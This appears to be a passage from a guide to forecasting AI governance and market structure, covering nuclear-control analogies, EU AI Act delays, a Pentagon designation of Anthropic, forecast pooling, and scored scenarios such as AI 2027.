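The closest precedent is the American attempt to put atomic energy under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies it for lessons about AI. In March 1946, a committee proposed that a UN authority own all uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear activity. The financier Bernard Baruch then rewrote the plan to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters, punish violators swiftly, and begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States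 gave up anything. The Soviet Union proposed instead that the United States destroy its bombs within three months. In December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

The table applies the second step of the procedure, mostly using Zaidi and Dafoe's comparisons.

| Feature | Atomic weapons in 1946 | AI in 2026 | Effect on the chance of a treaty |
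|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the technology | One government | Private companies in several countries | Lower |
| Harm that people have seen | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing comparable | Lower |
| Checking compliance | Hard, though uranium and bomb tests are physical | Harder for software, easier for chips | Lower |
| Economic value | Unclear | Already large | Lower |
| Value of getting further ahead | Levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack | No obvious limit | Lower |
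| Gap between the main rivals | Only one had the bomb | Both have strong models | Higher |
| What the rivals know of each other | Little | More | Higher |

The rows differ in importance, so a count of five against two is not a forecast. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan, including Stalin's determination to have a bomb. Even if one of those causes is missing today, an agreement may not be much more likely. They also warn that the episode is a single observation, so its mechanisms are better evidence than its outcome.

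One of these mechanisms applies directly to AI. Monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side exposes the other side's secrets, and Stalin saw foreign inspectors as a threat. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that use the nuclear comparison and finds that many therefore recommend monitoring chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, as the equivalent of uranium. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. Uranium also has no equivalent of released model weights, which anyone can copy.

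The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. They did not accept regular inspections of each other's missile sites until a 1987 treaty, forty-one years after Baruch's proposal. Based on this history, a forecaster should put the 2031 question at a few per cent and expect agreements that need little inspection to come first.

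She should give much higher odds to a proposal for such a treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe find that a frightening technology can bring radical plans into official policy, but that support for them can be shallow. Politicians and executives have already proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and most studies in Hatz's review that discuss it stress its limits.

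A forecast also shaped policy in the 1940s. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to do so that quickly. The first Soviet test, in August 1949, came four years after the first American one and surprised most American intelligence analysts. Officials who expected a long monopoly had seen little reason to bargain it away. A forecaster can look in speeches and budgets for signs of how long each government believes its country's lead in AI will last.

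### Aviation and biosafety

Zaidi and Dafoe call early efforts to control aviation the next best analogy for international control. Some of the studies Hatz reviewed also use aviation as an analogy for domestic regulation. They treat America's Federal Aviation Administration as a possible model for an oversight body, and one uses aviation's reporting of accidents and near-misses to design a similar system for AI. In both industries, private companies sell the product and a failure can hurt people who never bought it. But a plane crash is obvious and investigators can usually find its cause, whereas an AI system may fail unnoticed and for reasons nobody can reconstruct. The analogy therefore supports a forecast that governments will require incident reports, but it gives much weaker support to a forecast that those reports will improve safety as fast as they did in aviation.

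Biosafety rules sort laboratories into levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. In 2022 the State of AI Report predicted that an elected politician in Britain, the United States or the EU would back the same kind of regulation for labs that pursue general AI. The editors graded this a miss a year later. By then Anthropic had loosely modelled the AI safety levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy on the biosafety levels, so a company had used the analogy before any politician the editors could name.

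### The policy calls

The State of AI Report says its predictions about governments are worse than those about technology, but that weakness comes from its geopolitics predictions. The six policy predictions in its July 2026 breakdown scored 67%, with half credit for partially correct ones, slightly above its score for research. The breakdown covers most of the predictions that depended on a government.

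| Year of forecast | What the editors predicted | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers becomes an explicit part of the US-China trade war | Miss |
| 2022 | An elected politician backs regulating labs like biosafety labs | Miss |
| 2023 | Global AI governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit |
| 2023 | An American or British regulator investigates Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Hit |
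| 2023 | A generative AI media company faces an investigation over the 2024 US election | Partial |
| 2024 | Early implementation of the EU AI Act is softer than expected | Partial |
| 2025 | President Trump issues an order to ban state AI laws, and the Supreme Court finds it unconstitutional | Partial |

Neither hit required a government to do anything difficult. Opening an investigation commits a regulator to very little. The forecast about voluntary commitments predicted no change, and such forecasts are hard to beat when countries have to agree. The Council of Europe opened a binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024, just inside the deadline, but the treaty had not taken effect, so counting this forecast as a hit is defensible. The partial grade for the election call is generous, since the editors' explanation was that it hadn't happened yet. Grading it a miss would lower the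 policy score to 58%.

The forecast about chips came true, but after its deadline. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The decisive step arguably came in May 2020, when Washington stopped foreign chipmakers, including Taiwan's TSMC, from using American equipment to make chips for Huawei without a licence. Suppose a forecaster in 2018 had thought such a step 60% likely within four years. At a constant rate, that is only about a 20% chance in the first year (1 − 0.4^¼). When the year ended without it, an answer of 0.2 would have earned her a Brier score of 0.04, compared with 0.36 for an answer of 0.6. She could have believed in the trend and still scored well by converting her four-year probability to the one-year deadline.

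The 2025 prediction required both a presidential order and a Supreme Court ruling against it within the year. A president can sign an order in a day, and Trump issued one in December that used lawsuits and funding to pressure states. A case, however, normally takes years to reach the Supreme Court. If the order had a 60% chance of being issued and, once issued, a 3% chance of being ruled against within the year, the full prediction had about a 2% chance of coming true. Half credit for getting the order right is almost no evidence of the forecaster's skill.

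### Laws that slip

The EU AI Act took a little over three years to go from proposal to law and set dates on which its duties would begin. Duties for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and duties for systems built into regulated products a year later. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the earlier of the original dates.

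The State of AI Report predicted in October 2024 that early implementation of the EU AI Act would be softer than expected because lawmakers would worry that they had overreached. A year later it graded the prediction partially correct because the Commission was phasing in duties and starting with a voluntary code. This was weak evidence of softening, since the Act itself had set the phases. The Commission proposed postponing some of the duties the next month, so the grade was early by weeks if the proposal counts as softening, and by about nine months if only the adopted amendment does. The amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning apps that create fake nude images.

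Past EU laws would have helped with this forecast. Ten well-known ones split evenly.

| Started on the original date | Postponed by at least a year |
|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Solvency II (insurance) |
| Digital Markets Act | MiFID II (financial markets) |
| Digital Services Act | Medical Device Regulation |
| MiCA (crypto-assets) | Deforestation Regulation |
| DORA (banks' computer systems) | Company sustainability reporting, for most firms |

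Five of the 10 laws were delayed, which gives a 50% chance of delay under the uniform prior used for other reference classes, with a standard deviation of 14 points. This estimate is rough because the list consists of famous laws, and it may overrepresent delays because a delay can make a law famous. A better estimate would use every EU regulation scheduled to start in a given period and check when each began to apply.

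She would also look for signs of delay in the case itself. The AI Act's high-risk duties depended on technical standards that European standards bodies were supposed to finish in 2025, but the standards were late. Several of the postponed laws had similar trouble. Authorities had approved too few bodies to certify medical devices, and the computer systems for MiFID II weren't ready. MiCA and DORA needed technical rules too and still started on time, so late standards raise the chance of a delay without guaranteeing one.

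The list is more useful for forecasting what happens next. Lawmakers postponed Solvency II and the Deforestation Regulation more than once, and gave makers of older medical devices more time in 2023. Counting those three of the five cases as repeat delays, and starting from a uniform prior, gives a 57% chance that the high-risk duties will be delayed again or reduced before December 2027, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. Few companies planning for that date would consider another delay more likely than not, and the sample is too small to establish that it is, but a forecast of 10% would be hard to defend.

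The base rate is much lower for new laws in the United States. Members of Congress introduce well over 10,000 bills in a two-year term, and roughly 1 to 3% become law. Most never get a committee vote, so bills that have passed committee become law at a much higher rate. Lawmakers also copy the text of stalled bills into large spending or defence bills that have to pass. A forecaster should therefore check whether a question is about an AI bill or the rule it contains, and give the bill a lower probability of becoming law.

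### Decisions by a few officials

In early 2026 the US defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the department would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

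None of the ten predictions that the State of AI editors made in October 2025 was about an American agency penalising an American lab. The closest, which they graded as correct, was that a major lab would release open models to win over the administration. In making it, the editors at least assumed that labs could gain from pleasing officials.

The designation is a hard case for anyone who forecasts AI policy from aviation, medicines or nuclear power. In those industries regulators demand more caution than companies want, through published rules that apply to every firm. Here the company wanted limits on the use of its product, the government objected, and it penalized only that firm. A forecaster who had listed differences as well as similarities would have come closer. Private control is the main difference from early nuclear technology in Zaidi and Dafoe's list, and it implies that a government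 may one day disagree with a company about how to use what the company built. She could not have predicted from the list when that would happen or that the Pentagon would respond with this designation.

Defence procurement would have been a better reference class than safety regulation. Armed forces often drop suppliers whose terms they dislike, so losing the contract was a likely outcome. A designation goes further, because it also restricts what other contractors may use in their work for the department. The law behind such designations was written to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems and had never been used against an American AI company, so forecasters had almost no precedent to start from.

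Individual officials matter much more in such cases than in lawmaking. Baruch rewrote the 1946 plan partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report, and Truman had appointed him mainly to please Congress. A base rate of arms-control proposals would not have captured either fact. It is more useful to ask which powers an official can use without anyone's consent, what the downsides would be, and what the official has already threatened. Khong's work is a reason to ask which past case the official has in mind as well. An official who thinks of a lab as an arms supplier will expect obedience from it, while one who thinks of it as a software vendor will expect a licence agreement with terms.

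Forecasting becomes easier again once a decision reaches the courts. Before the appeal, a forecaster who gave each of the three judges an independent 60% chance of siding with the government would have put its chance of winning at about 65%, so neither result should have surprised her. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026), and the panel's ruling still stood in mid-November. Federal appeals courts sit as a full court in fewer than 1% of their cases. A rehearing is more likely here than in most cases because the panel was split and its ruling conflicts with an August decision by a federal court in California, which found a parallel designation under a different law to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Even so, the chance of a rehearing is probably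 not close to even.

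## Combining history, models and expert judgement

A forecaster who uses past cases, a cost model and expert opinion on the same question will usually get several different answers. Suppose the question is whether the three largest companies will receive more than 80% of the revenue from AI models in 2031. In an invented example, 30% of comparable markets were that concentrated at a similar age, a model based on training costs gives a probability of 75%, and the median expert estimate is 55%. The client probably wants one number, which the forecaster can produce by pooling, or combining the forecasts by a stated rule. The choice of rule and weights can matter as much as the inputs.

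### Two ways to average

The most common rule is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights it gives

(30 + 75 + 55) / 3 ≈ 53%

The logarithmic pool averages log-odds instead, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), so 75% means odds of 3 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. The three inputs have log-odds of −0.85, 1.10 and 0.20. These average 0.15, and converting back gives

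1 / (1 + *e*^(−0.15)) ≈ 54%

The two rules give similar results here because no input is close to 0 or 100%. They would give different results if the experts were nearly certain that the market would stay open. In the table, the other two inputs stay at 30% and 75%.

| Expert median | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 54% |
| 2% | 36% | 23% |
| 0.2% | 35% | 12% |

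Changing one expert's forecast from 2% to 0.2% barely moves the average of probabilities, even though 0.2% is a much bolder claim. It moves the average of log-odds a lot, which helps if the expert knows something and hurts if 0.2% was a careless answer.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging probabilities with a case in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the forecaster has no idea which to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right and each is equally likely to be right, 5.5% is the correct answer.

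*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows more generally that each rule is correct for a particular way of producing the inputs. A weighted average is exact when one of several alternative cases applies and the weights are the chances of those cases. An equal-weight average of log-odds is exact when two sources report the same evidence. If two sources have independent evidence and started from the same base rate, both averages move the forecast too little, because each source's evidence should move it further. The forecaster should then multiply the two sources' odds and divide once by the base-rate odds, so that the base rate isn't counted twice.

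In the example, this would apply if the experts and the builder of the cost model had all started from 30%, and separate evidence had moved them to 55% and 75%:

3 × 1.22 × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 8.6

Odds of 8.6 to 1 are a probability of about 90%, higher than any of the inputs. In AI, the evidence behind expert forecasts and models is seldom separate, since experts read the same published estimates of training costs that go into the models. If those estimates are the only reason the experts raised their forecast from 30% to 55%, they are reading the model's evidence more cautiously, and an average is a better estimate than 90%.

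Some researchers take a middle course called extremizing, which multiplies the average log-odds by a factor greater than 1 to push the forecast away from 50%. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments, and *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) cites work showing that a plain average of probabilities is, on average, not extreme enough. A factor of 2 turns 80% into 94%. Extremizing makes sense for a crowd in which each person has different information, but it is hard to justify for three inputs that overlap heavily. Here a factor of 2 would only raise the forecast from 54% to 57%.

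### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Averaging the three inputs gives a better Brier score, on average, than picking one at random. If the market does become that concentrated, the inputs score 0.49, 0.06 and 0.20, an average of 0.25, while the pooled forecast of 53% scores 0.22. If it doesn't, the three average 0.32 and the pooled forecast scores 0.28. The gain is 0.034 either way because it equals the variance of the three forecasts. The best single input still beats the pooled forecast in both cases, but the forecaster doesn't know in advance which one it is.

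She could try to find out from past errors. In 1969 Bates and Granger suggested weights that fall as a source's average squared error rises:

weight = (1 / source's average squared error) / (sum of the same quantity over all sources)

If past Brier scores had averaged 0.20 for historical rates, 0.25 for the cost model and 0.16 for the experts, the weights would be 33%, 26% and 41%, and the pooled forecast would be 52%. That is only about one point away from the equal-weight forecast, even though the experts' record in this example is much better than the model's.

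*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and finds that simple averages are very hard to beat. In M4, a large competition between forecasting methods, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly series. Researchers call the strong performance of simple averages the forecast combination puzzle, because in theory better-designed weights should be more accurate. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes Smith and Wallis's explanation that forecasters have to estimate the weights, and if the best weights are close to equal, the estimation error reduces accuracy more than the better weights improve it.

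Suppose two forecasting methods have independent, normally distributed errors that average zero, with variances of 4 and 6. The best weights, 60% and 40%, give the combined forecast an error variance of 2.4. Equal weights give 2.5, only 4% more. A forecaster who estimates the weights from five past forecasts by each method gets about 2.8 on average, because five errors are a poor guide to which method is better. She needs about 23 past forecasts by each method before her estimated weights do as well as equal ones.

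*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) reports that two sets of weights for combining forecasts must be surprisingly different before a test can distinguish their results. Nobody has a scored five-year forecast of the AI industry's structure, so there is no data for such a test.

Equal weights still depend on what the forecaster counts as a source. If she adds a second cost model that also gives 75%, the equal-weight average rises from 53% to 59%, though she has learned almost nothing. It is better to group sources that use the same evidence, average within each group, and then average the groups. The same problem affects panels. If the errors of *n* experts have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as accurate as that of

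*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth barely more than that.

Structural breaks also make it harder to combine forecasts. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) mentions them as a suspected reason why estimated weights perform erratically. Errors from before a break can mislead, so a forecaster might calculate the weights from recent errors only. But Wang and colleagues warn that the weights become too noisy if the period is too short, and few new errors are available just after a break. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) tested, on simulated data, corrections that use the persistence of a combination's past errors to improve its next forecast. The corrections did worse in the first twelve periods after a break than later, and they made forecasts worse when the errors of both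 underlying forecasts became less persistent.

### Weighting history by the chance that it still applies

Without a track record, a forecaster can still argue for unequal weights from what she knows about the inputs. If *h* is the weight on the historical rate, and the cost model and the experts share the rest equally, the pooled forecast in percent is

65 − 35*h*

because 65 is the average of the other two inputs. Putting 60% of the weight on history gives 44%, and 20% gives 58%.

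The possibility of a structural break offers one way to choose. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the process which produced the historical cases has changed, and a 60% chance of high concentration if it has. The historical input becomes

0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42%

By the result of Tammet and colleagues, a weighted average is exact here because either the old process or the new one applies. Replacing 30% with 42% raises the equal-weight forecast from 53% to 57%.

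The 60% for the new process needs its own evidence, such as the record of markets after earlier breaks. If the forecaster instead uses the average of the cost model and the experts, she gets 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 65 = 44%, the same result as a 60% weight on history. She can therefore read the weight on history as the chance that the old process still holds, so she shouldn't lower the weight because of a possible break and then discount the rate for the same break.

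The chance of a break grows with the forecast horizon. A 10% chance each year gives about a 41% chance of at least one break over five years, close to the figure above.

| Years ahead | Chance of no break | Historical rate after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 33% |
| 3 | 73% | 38% |
| 5 | 59% | 42% |
| 10 | 35% | 50% |

Expert judgement and models also get less accurate over longer horizons, so a long horizon is not enough reason by itself to choose them over historical comparisons. The logic of fixed costs will still hold in 2036, but the cost model also needs a figure for the growth of training costs, and that figure may be out of date before 2028.

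### Relevance, feedback and incentives

Adding cases to a reference class reduces the noise in its rate, but not the error from differences between the older markets and AI. If the true rate for AI differs from that of the older markets by 20 points, a rate from 20 cases will typically be off by about 22 points, and one from 200 cases by about 20. After about two dozen cases, checking whether the same mechanism is at work in AI is more useful than collecting more cases.

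For the 2031 question, markets where firms spread heavy research spending over their sales deserve the most weight, because AI labs do the same. Rates from markets whose rules prevented the behaviour that now matters deserve very little, as the cost studies of regulated airlines showed. Forecasters using the same logic as the cost model have twice had to push back the shakeout they expected, so it is fair to give the model's 75% estimate less than a full share of the weight.

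Experts deserve more weight on subjects where they get quick feedback, and few get any on market structure. One solution is to ask them about parts of the question. Suppose engineers who see training budgets think there is a 50% chance that training costs will outgrow the labs' revenue through 2030. If past markets suggest an 80% chance of high concentration in that case and 30% otherwise, the forecast is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. This happens to match the experts' direct answer, but people who disagree with it can now identify which estimate they dispute, and the one about training costs can be checked by the end of 2030. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) describes three experiments in which people estimated the components of an uncertain quantity and multiplied them. This reduced the median error ratio by 36%, 50% and 67% compared with estimating the total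 directly.

Incentives can bias even an expert who has all the relevant knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study of more than 10,000 cases in which experts adjusted a model's forecasts of drug sales. The experts raised the forecast 57% of the time and lowered it 42%, and after they learned of this bias they still raised it 54% of the time. Armstrong and colleagues recommend not telling forecasters what the forecast is for. In AI, the direction of the bias may depend on the audience. A leading lab has reason to predict that few rivals will survive when it is selling shares, and that many will when a competition agency is asking.

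### The case for conservatism

Armstrong and colleagues would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to move far from the historical record. Their "Golden Rule" is to be conservative, meaning consistent with accumulated knowledge about both the situation and forecasting methods. They derived 28 guidelines from it and found 105 papers with experimental comparisons, of which 102 supported the guidelines. Ignoring a single guideline raised forecast errors by more than two-fifths on average. They say forecasters should answer claims that things are different now with "demands for evidence", and they blame that belief for failed forecasts from the Dutch tulip bubble to dot-com shares.

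Their rule for conservative forecasting is to use what is known about the situation, even when that means predicting change. If a company with a small share of the baked-bean market cuts its price by 20%, forecasting constant sales would not be conservative, because everyone knows that price cuts raise sales. Similarly, evidence on training costs would count as knowledge about AI markets, so a forecaster who followed the rule would have to use it.

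The average effect is less reliable than it looks, because about half of the guidelines with a measured effect rest on a single paper each. The guideline that matters most here, to use the longest available series of relevant data, has not been tested in any experimental comparison. The rule also depends on what a forecaster accepts as knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues dismissed the UN climate panel's warming forecasts because an audit by Green and Armstrong found that the panel had broken 72 of 89 forecasting principles. But the forecasts drew on the physics of greenhouse gases, which is also accumulated knowledge, and the following decade was the warmest on record.

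Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, accepted the rule's main idea but objected to applying it without looking at the data. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated*, replied that the rule already requires an analysis of the conditions. They agreed that it would be reasonable to count one more opposing study, which would make the tally 102 studies for the rule and 4 against. They also conceded, after another commentator objected to the word "conservative", that their use of it differs somewhat from the dictionary's.

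The more serious objection is that the historical record misleads after a location shift. *Forecasting* notes that naive forecasts are often hard to beat in that situation. Defenders of the rule can fairly answer that it never recommended using data from before the shift, because those data are no longer relevant. But then the rule can't settle whether a shift has happened, and forecasters need evidence about the shift to decide that.

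Bayes' rule turns the demand for evidence into a calculation. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 15% chance that the process has changed, which discounts the historical rate of 30% to 34.5%. Her method then misses on the same side five times in a row. This happens by luck one time in 16, and she thinks it would happen 90% of the time after a shift. The odds of a shift rise from 0.15/0.85 to

(0.15 / 0.85) × (0.9 / 0.0625) ≈ 2.5

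or a probability of about 72%. The discounted rate becomes 0.28 × 30 + 0.72 × 60, or about 52%. A forecaster who started at 15% was conservative in the useful sense, since she gave history most of the weight until she had a specific reason to change her mind. One who started at 0% could never have changed it.

### When nobody can defend the weights

The pooled forecast of 65 − 35*h* falls below 50% when history gets more than 43% of the weight. A client who will act only if high concentration is more likely than not therefore needs to know which side of 43% the weight should fall on, and few analysts could defend an answer. The analyst can report that weights between 20% and 60% give forecasts from 58% down to 44%. If the client would do the same thing anywhere in that range, the choice of weight doesn't matter. Otherwise, the client can look for actions that would turn out well in several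 futures.

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) takes this approach to the AI market. Gahntz asks how interchangeable AI models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. Combining two possible answers to each question gives four scenarios.

| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Expensive to build? | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | No | Makers and distributors of applications |
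| Brent Crude AI | Yes | Yes | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Not in specialist fields | No | Firms with proprietary data in a particular industry |
| Big AI | No | Yes | The largest technology companies and leading labs |

Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios. Gahntz argues that only the Big AI scenario would justify the valuations of the leading labs. He recommends that governments choose policies that work in all or most of them, such as requiring interoperability, making it easier to switch cloud providers, using public procurement to support alternatives, and attaching conditions to public spending on AI.

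A payoff calculation shows why such policies need less forecasting. In an invented example, a fund for industry-specific models gives a government 8 points under Specialized Frontiers and loses it 2 points under each of the other three scenarios. Easier cloud switching gives it 2 points in every scenario. If *p* is the chance of Specialized Frontiers, the fund is better only when 8*p* − 2(1 − *p*) is more than 2, so *p* must be above 40%. To choose between the two policies, the government only has to judge whether Specialized Frontiers is more than 40% likely, rather than estimate probabilities for all four scenarios.

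A policy that works in every scenario may still fail in a future that the scenarios leave out. Neither of Gahntz's variables, for example, measures the speed of AI progress. The think tank CFG has five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement, and places them on two axes, the speed of progress and how concentrated development is. CFG's *The future of AI* says they were chosen for plausibility and diversity. A rule on cloud switching that takes three years to negotiate might help in all of Gahntz's scenarios but come too late in CFG's takeoff. CFG's *AI Preparedness* lists twenty policy options and warns that a government that bets heavily on one outcome will be unprepared for another.

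### Making scenarios testable

Critics object that nobody can score a set of scenarios. If four scenarios cover every combination of two variables, one of them will always seem to have come true, and an author who gave no probabilities can't have been wrong. Adding detail to a single story makes it more convincing but less likely. If a story has ten developments, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

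Adding probabilities to Gahntz's scenarios would make it possible to score them against what happens. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that competitive models stay expensive to build. She puts the chance that they become interchangeable at 40% if they stay expensive and 70% if they don't, since cheap entry should bring in more imitators. That gives 42% for Big AI, 28% for Brent Crude AI, 21% for Generic AI and 9% for Specialized Frontiers. Her score is the sum of the squared differences between these probabilities and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the scenario that happens and 0 for the others, so lower is better. If Big AI happens, she scores 0.47, against 0.75 for a forecast of 25% for each scenario. If Specialized Frontiers happens, she scores 1.13, which is worse than the equal forecast's 0.75.

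She would still have to wait years for a score, and people might disagree about which scenario had occurred. Early indicators shorten the wait. One could be whether the best open-weight model is more than twelve months behind the best closed one at the end of 2027. The second column of the table gives her (invented) chance of seeing such a gap in each scenario, and the last two update her probabilities by Bayes' rule.

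| Scenario | Probability now | Chance of a lag over 12 months | If the lag is over 12 months | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big AI | 42% | 60% | 67% | 27% |
| Brent Crude AI | 28% | 30% | 22% | 31% |
| Generic AI | 21% | 5% | 3% | 32% |
| Specialized Frontiers | 9% | 30% | 7% | 10% |

Multiplying the first two columns and adding the results gives a 37% chance of such a lag. Anyone can score this forecast at the end of 2027. If she also writes down the conditional chances in advance, she can't decide afterwards that Generic AI had implied a long lag all along.

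*AI 2027* tells one detailed story instead of four. The AI Futures Project, whose staff include Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It describes progress from 2025 to the end of 2027, by which time AI has automated coding and then surpassed humans at everything. The story includes enough numbers to grade, and the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. For instance, *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on a test of fixing software would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score actually reached 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted.

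The 65% grade also depends on how the predictions are weighted. It is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, because 7 of the 15 concerned computing power and most of those were on schedule. The authors preferred the lower figure because they consider computing power less central than other measures of progress. Their reason is sensible, but they gave it after seeing both results.

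The prediction most relevant to market structure did worse. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by 3 to 9 months. The AI Futures Project now estimates the lead among American labs at 0 to 2 months. One reader replied that no company was clearly ahead any more because the labs had specialised in different things, which sounds closer to Gahntz's Specialized Frontiers than to Big AI. A single figure for the pace can't capture this error, because it assumes that events are following the predicted path and only the speed is wrong.

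The story also had the leading company reaching annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion by 2026. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue annualises to about $46 billion, which is close to the story's figure, but the company was aiming for a valuation of only $1.4 trillion in November.

Other forecasters have attached questions to a scenario from the start. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the AI Digest survey as a way of tracking something like an "AI 2027 worldview". AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to register forecasts for another year and reported how the group's staff had done on the 2025 questions. Three of them did well, placing 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, but the list includes only staff who agreed to share their names.

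*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) applies similar discipline to someone else's forecast, a 2024 essay predicting artificial general intelligence by 2027. Of eight major predictions, it grades three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The wrong one, that open-source models would fade, was about market structure. The scorecard also lists in advance the evidence that would change each verdict. This is perhaps its most useful feature, because otherwise a prediction could be graded "on track" until it failed.

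### A dashboard for competition

Scenario writers usually choose their own indicators and may be tempted to pick ones that fit their story. In *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (2026), Reiko Aoki, of the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, proposes a general dashboard of six indices for competition agencies. The table pairs each index with a figure that could stand in for it, but the pairings are only illustrations and are not part of her proposal.

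| Aoki's index | Possible measure | Recent value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market power | HHI of AI assistants, by users | 3,026–3,102 | Sensor Tower |
| Entry and scaling | Number of language-model developers | 47, up from 9 in January 2024 | OECD |
| Innovation | Quality-adjusted price of using a model | Down nearly 80% in 27 months | OECD |
| Market mobility | Change of leader by revenue | Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026 | The Next Web |
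| Switching | Consumers still paying the same provider after a year | 20–45% | Egan and colleagues |
| Access to strategic inputs | Nvidia's share of AI chips | 80–92% | Küsters and Kullas |

The top and bottom rows show a concentrated industry, and the four between them show a competitive one. An agency that looked only at the HHI would have missed the change of leader. Entry and switching may also change before market shares do, which would make them useful early warnings, but nobody has shown this for AI yet.

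Aoki would let the weights on the indices vary between technologies and over time. This is reasonable for describing a market, since switching costs matter more for cloud storage than for chatbots. For forecasting, it brings back the problem scenarios were meant to avoid, because an analyst who can change the weights each year can make the dashboard show rising or falling competition almost at will. The analyst could avoid this by publishing the six indices separately, or by fixing the weights and thresholds before each year's data arrive.

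The dashboard could also provide the track record that pooling needs. A forecaster who predicts all six indices every quarter will have 24 scored forecasts after a year, about the number at which estimated weights performed as well as equal ones in the example above. But because the indices move together, those 24 forecasts would provide less information than 24 independent ones, so she would probably need two or three years.
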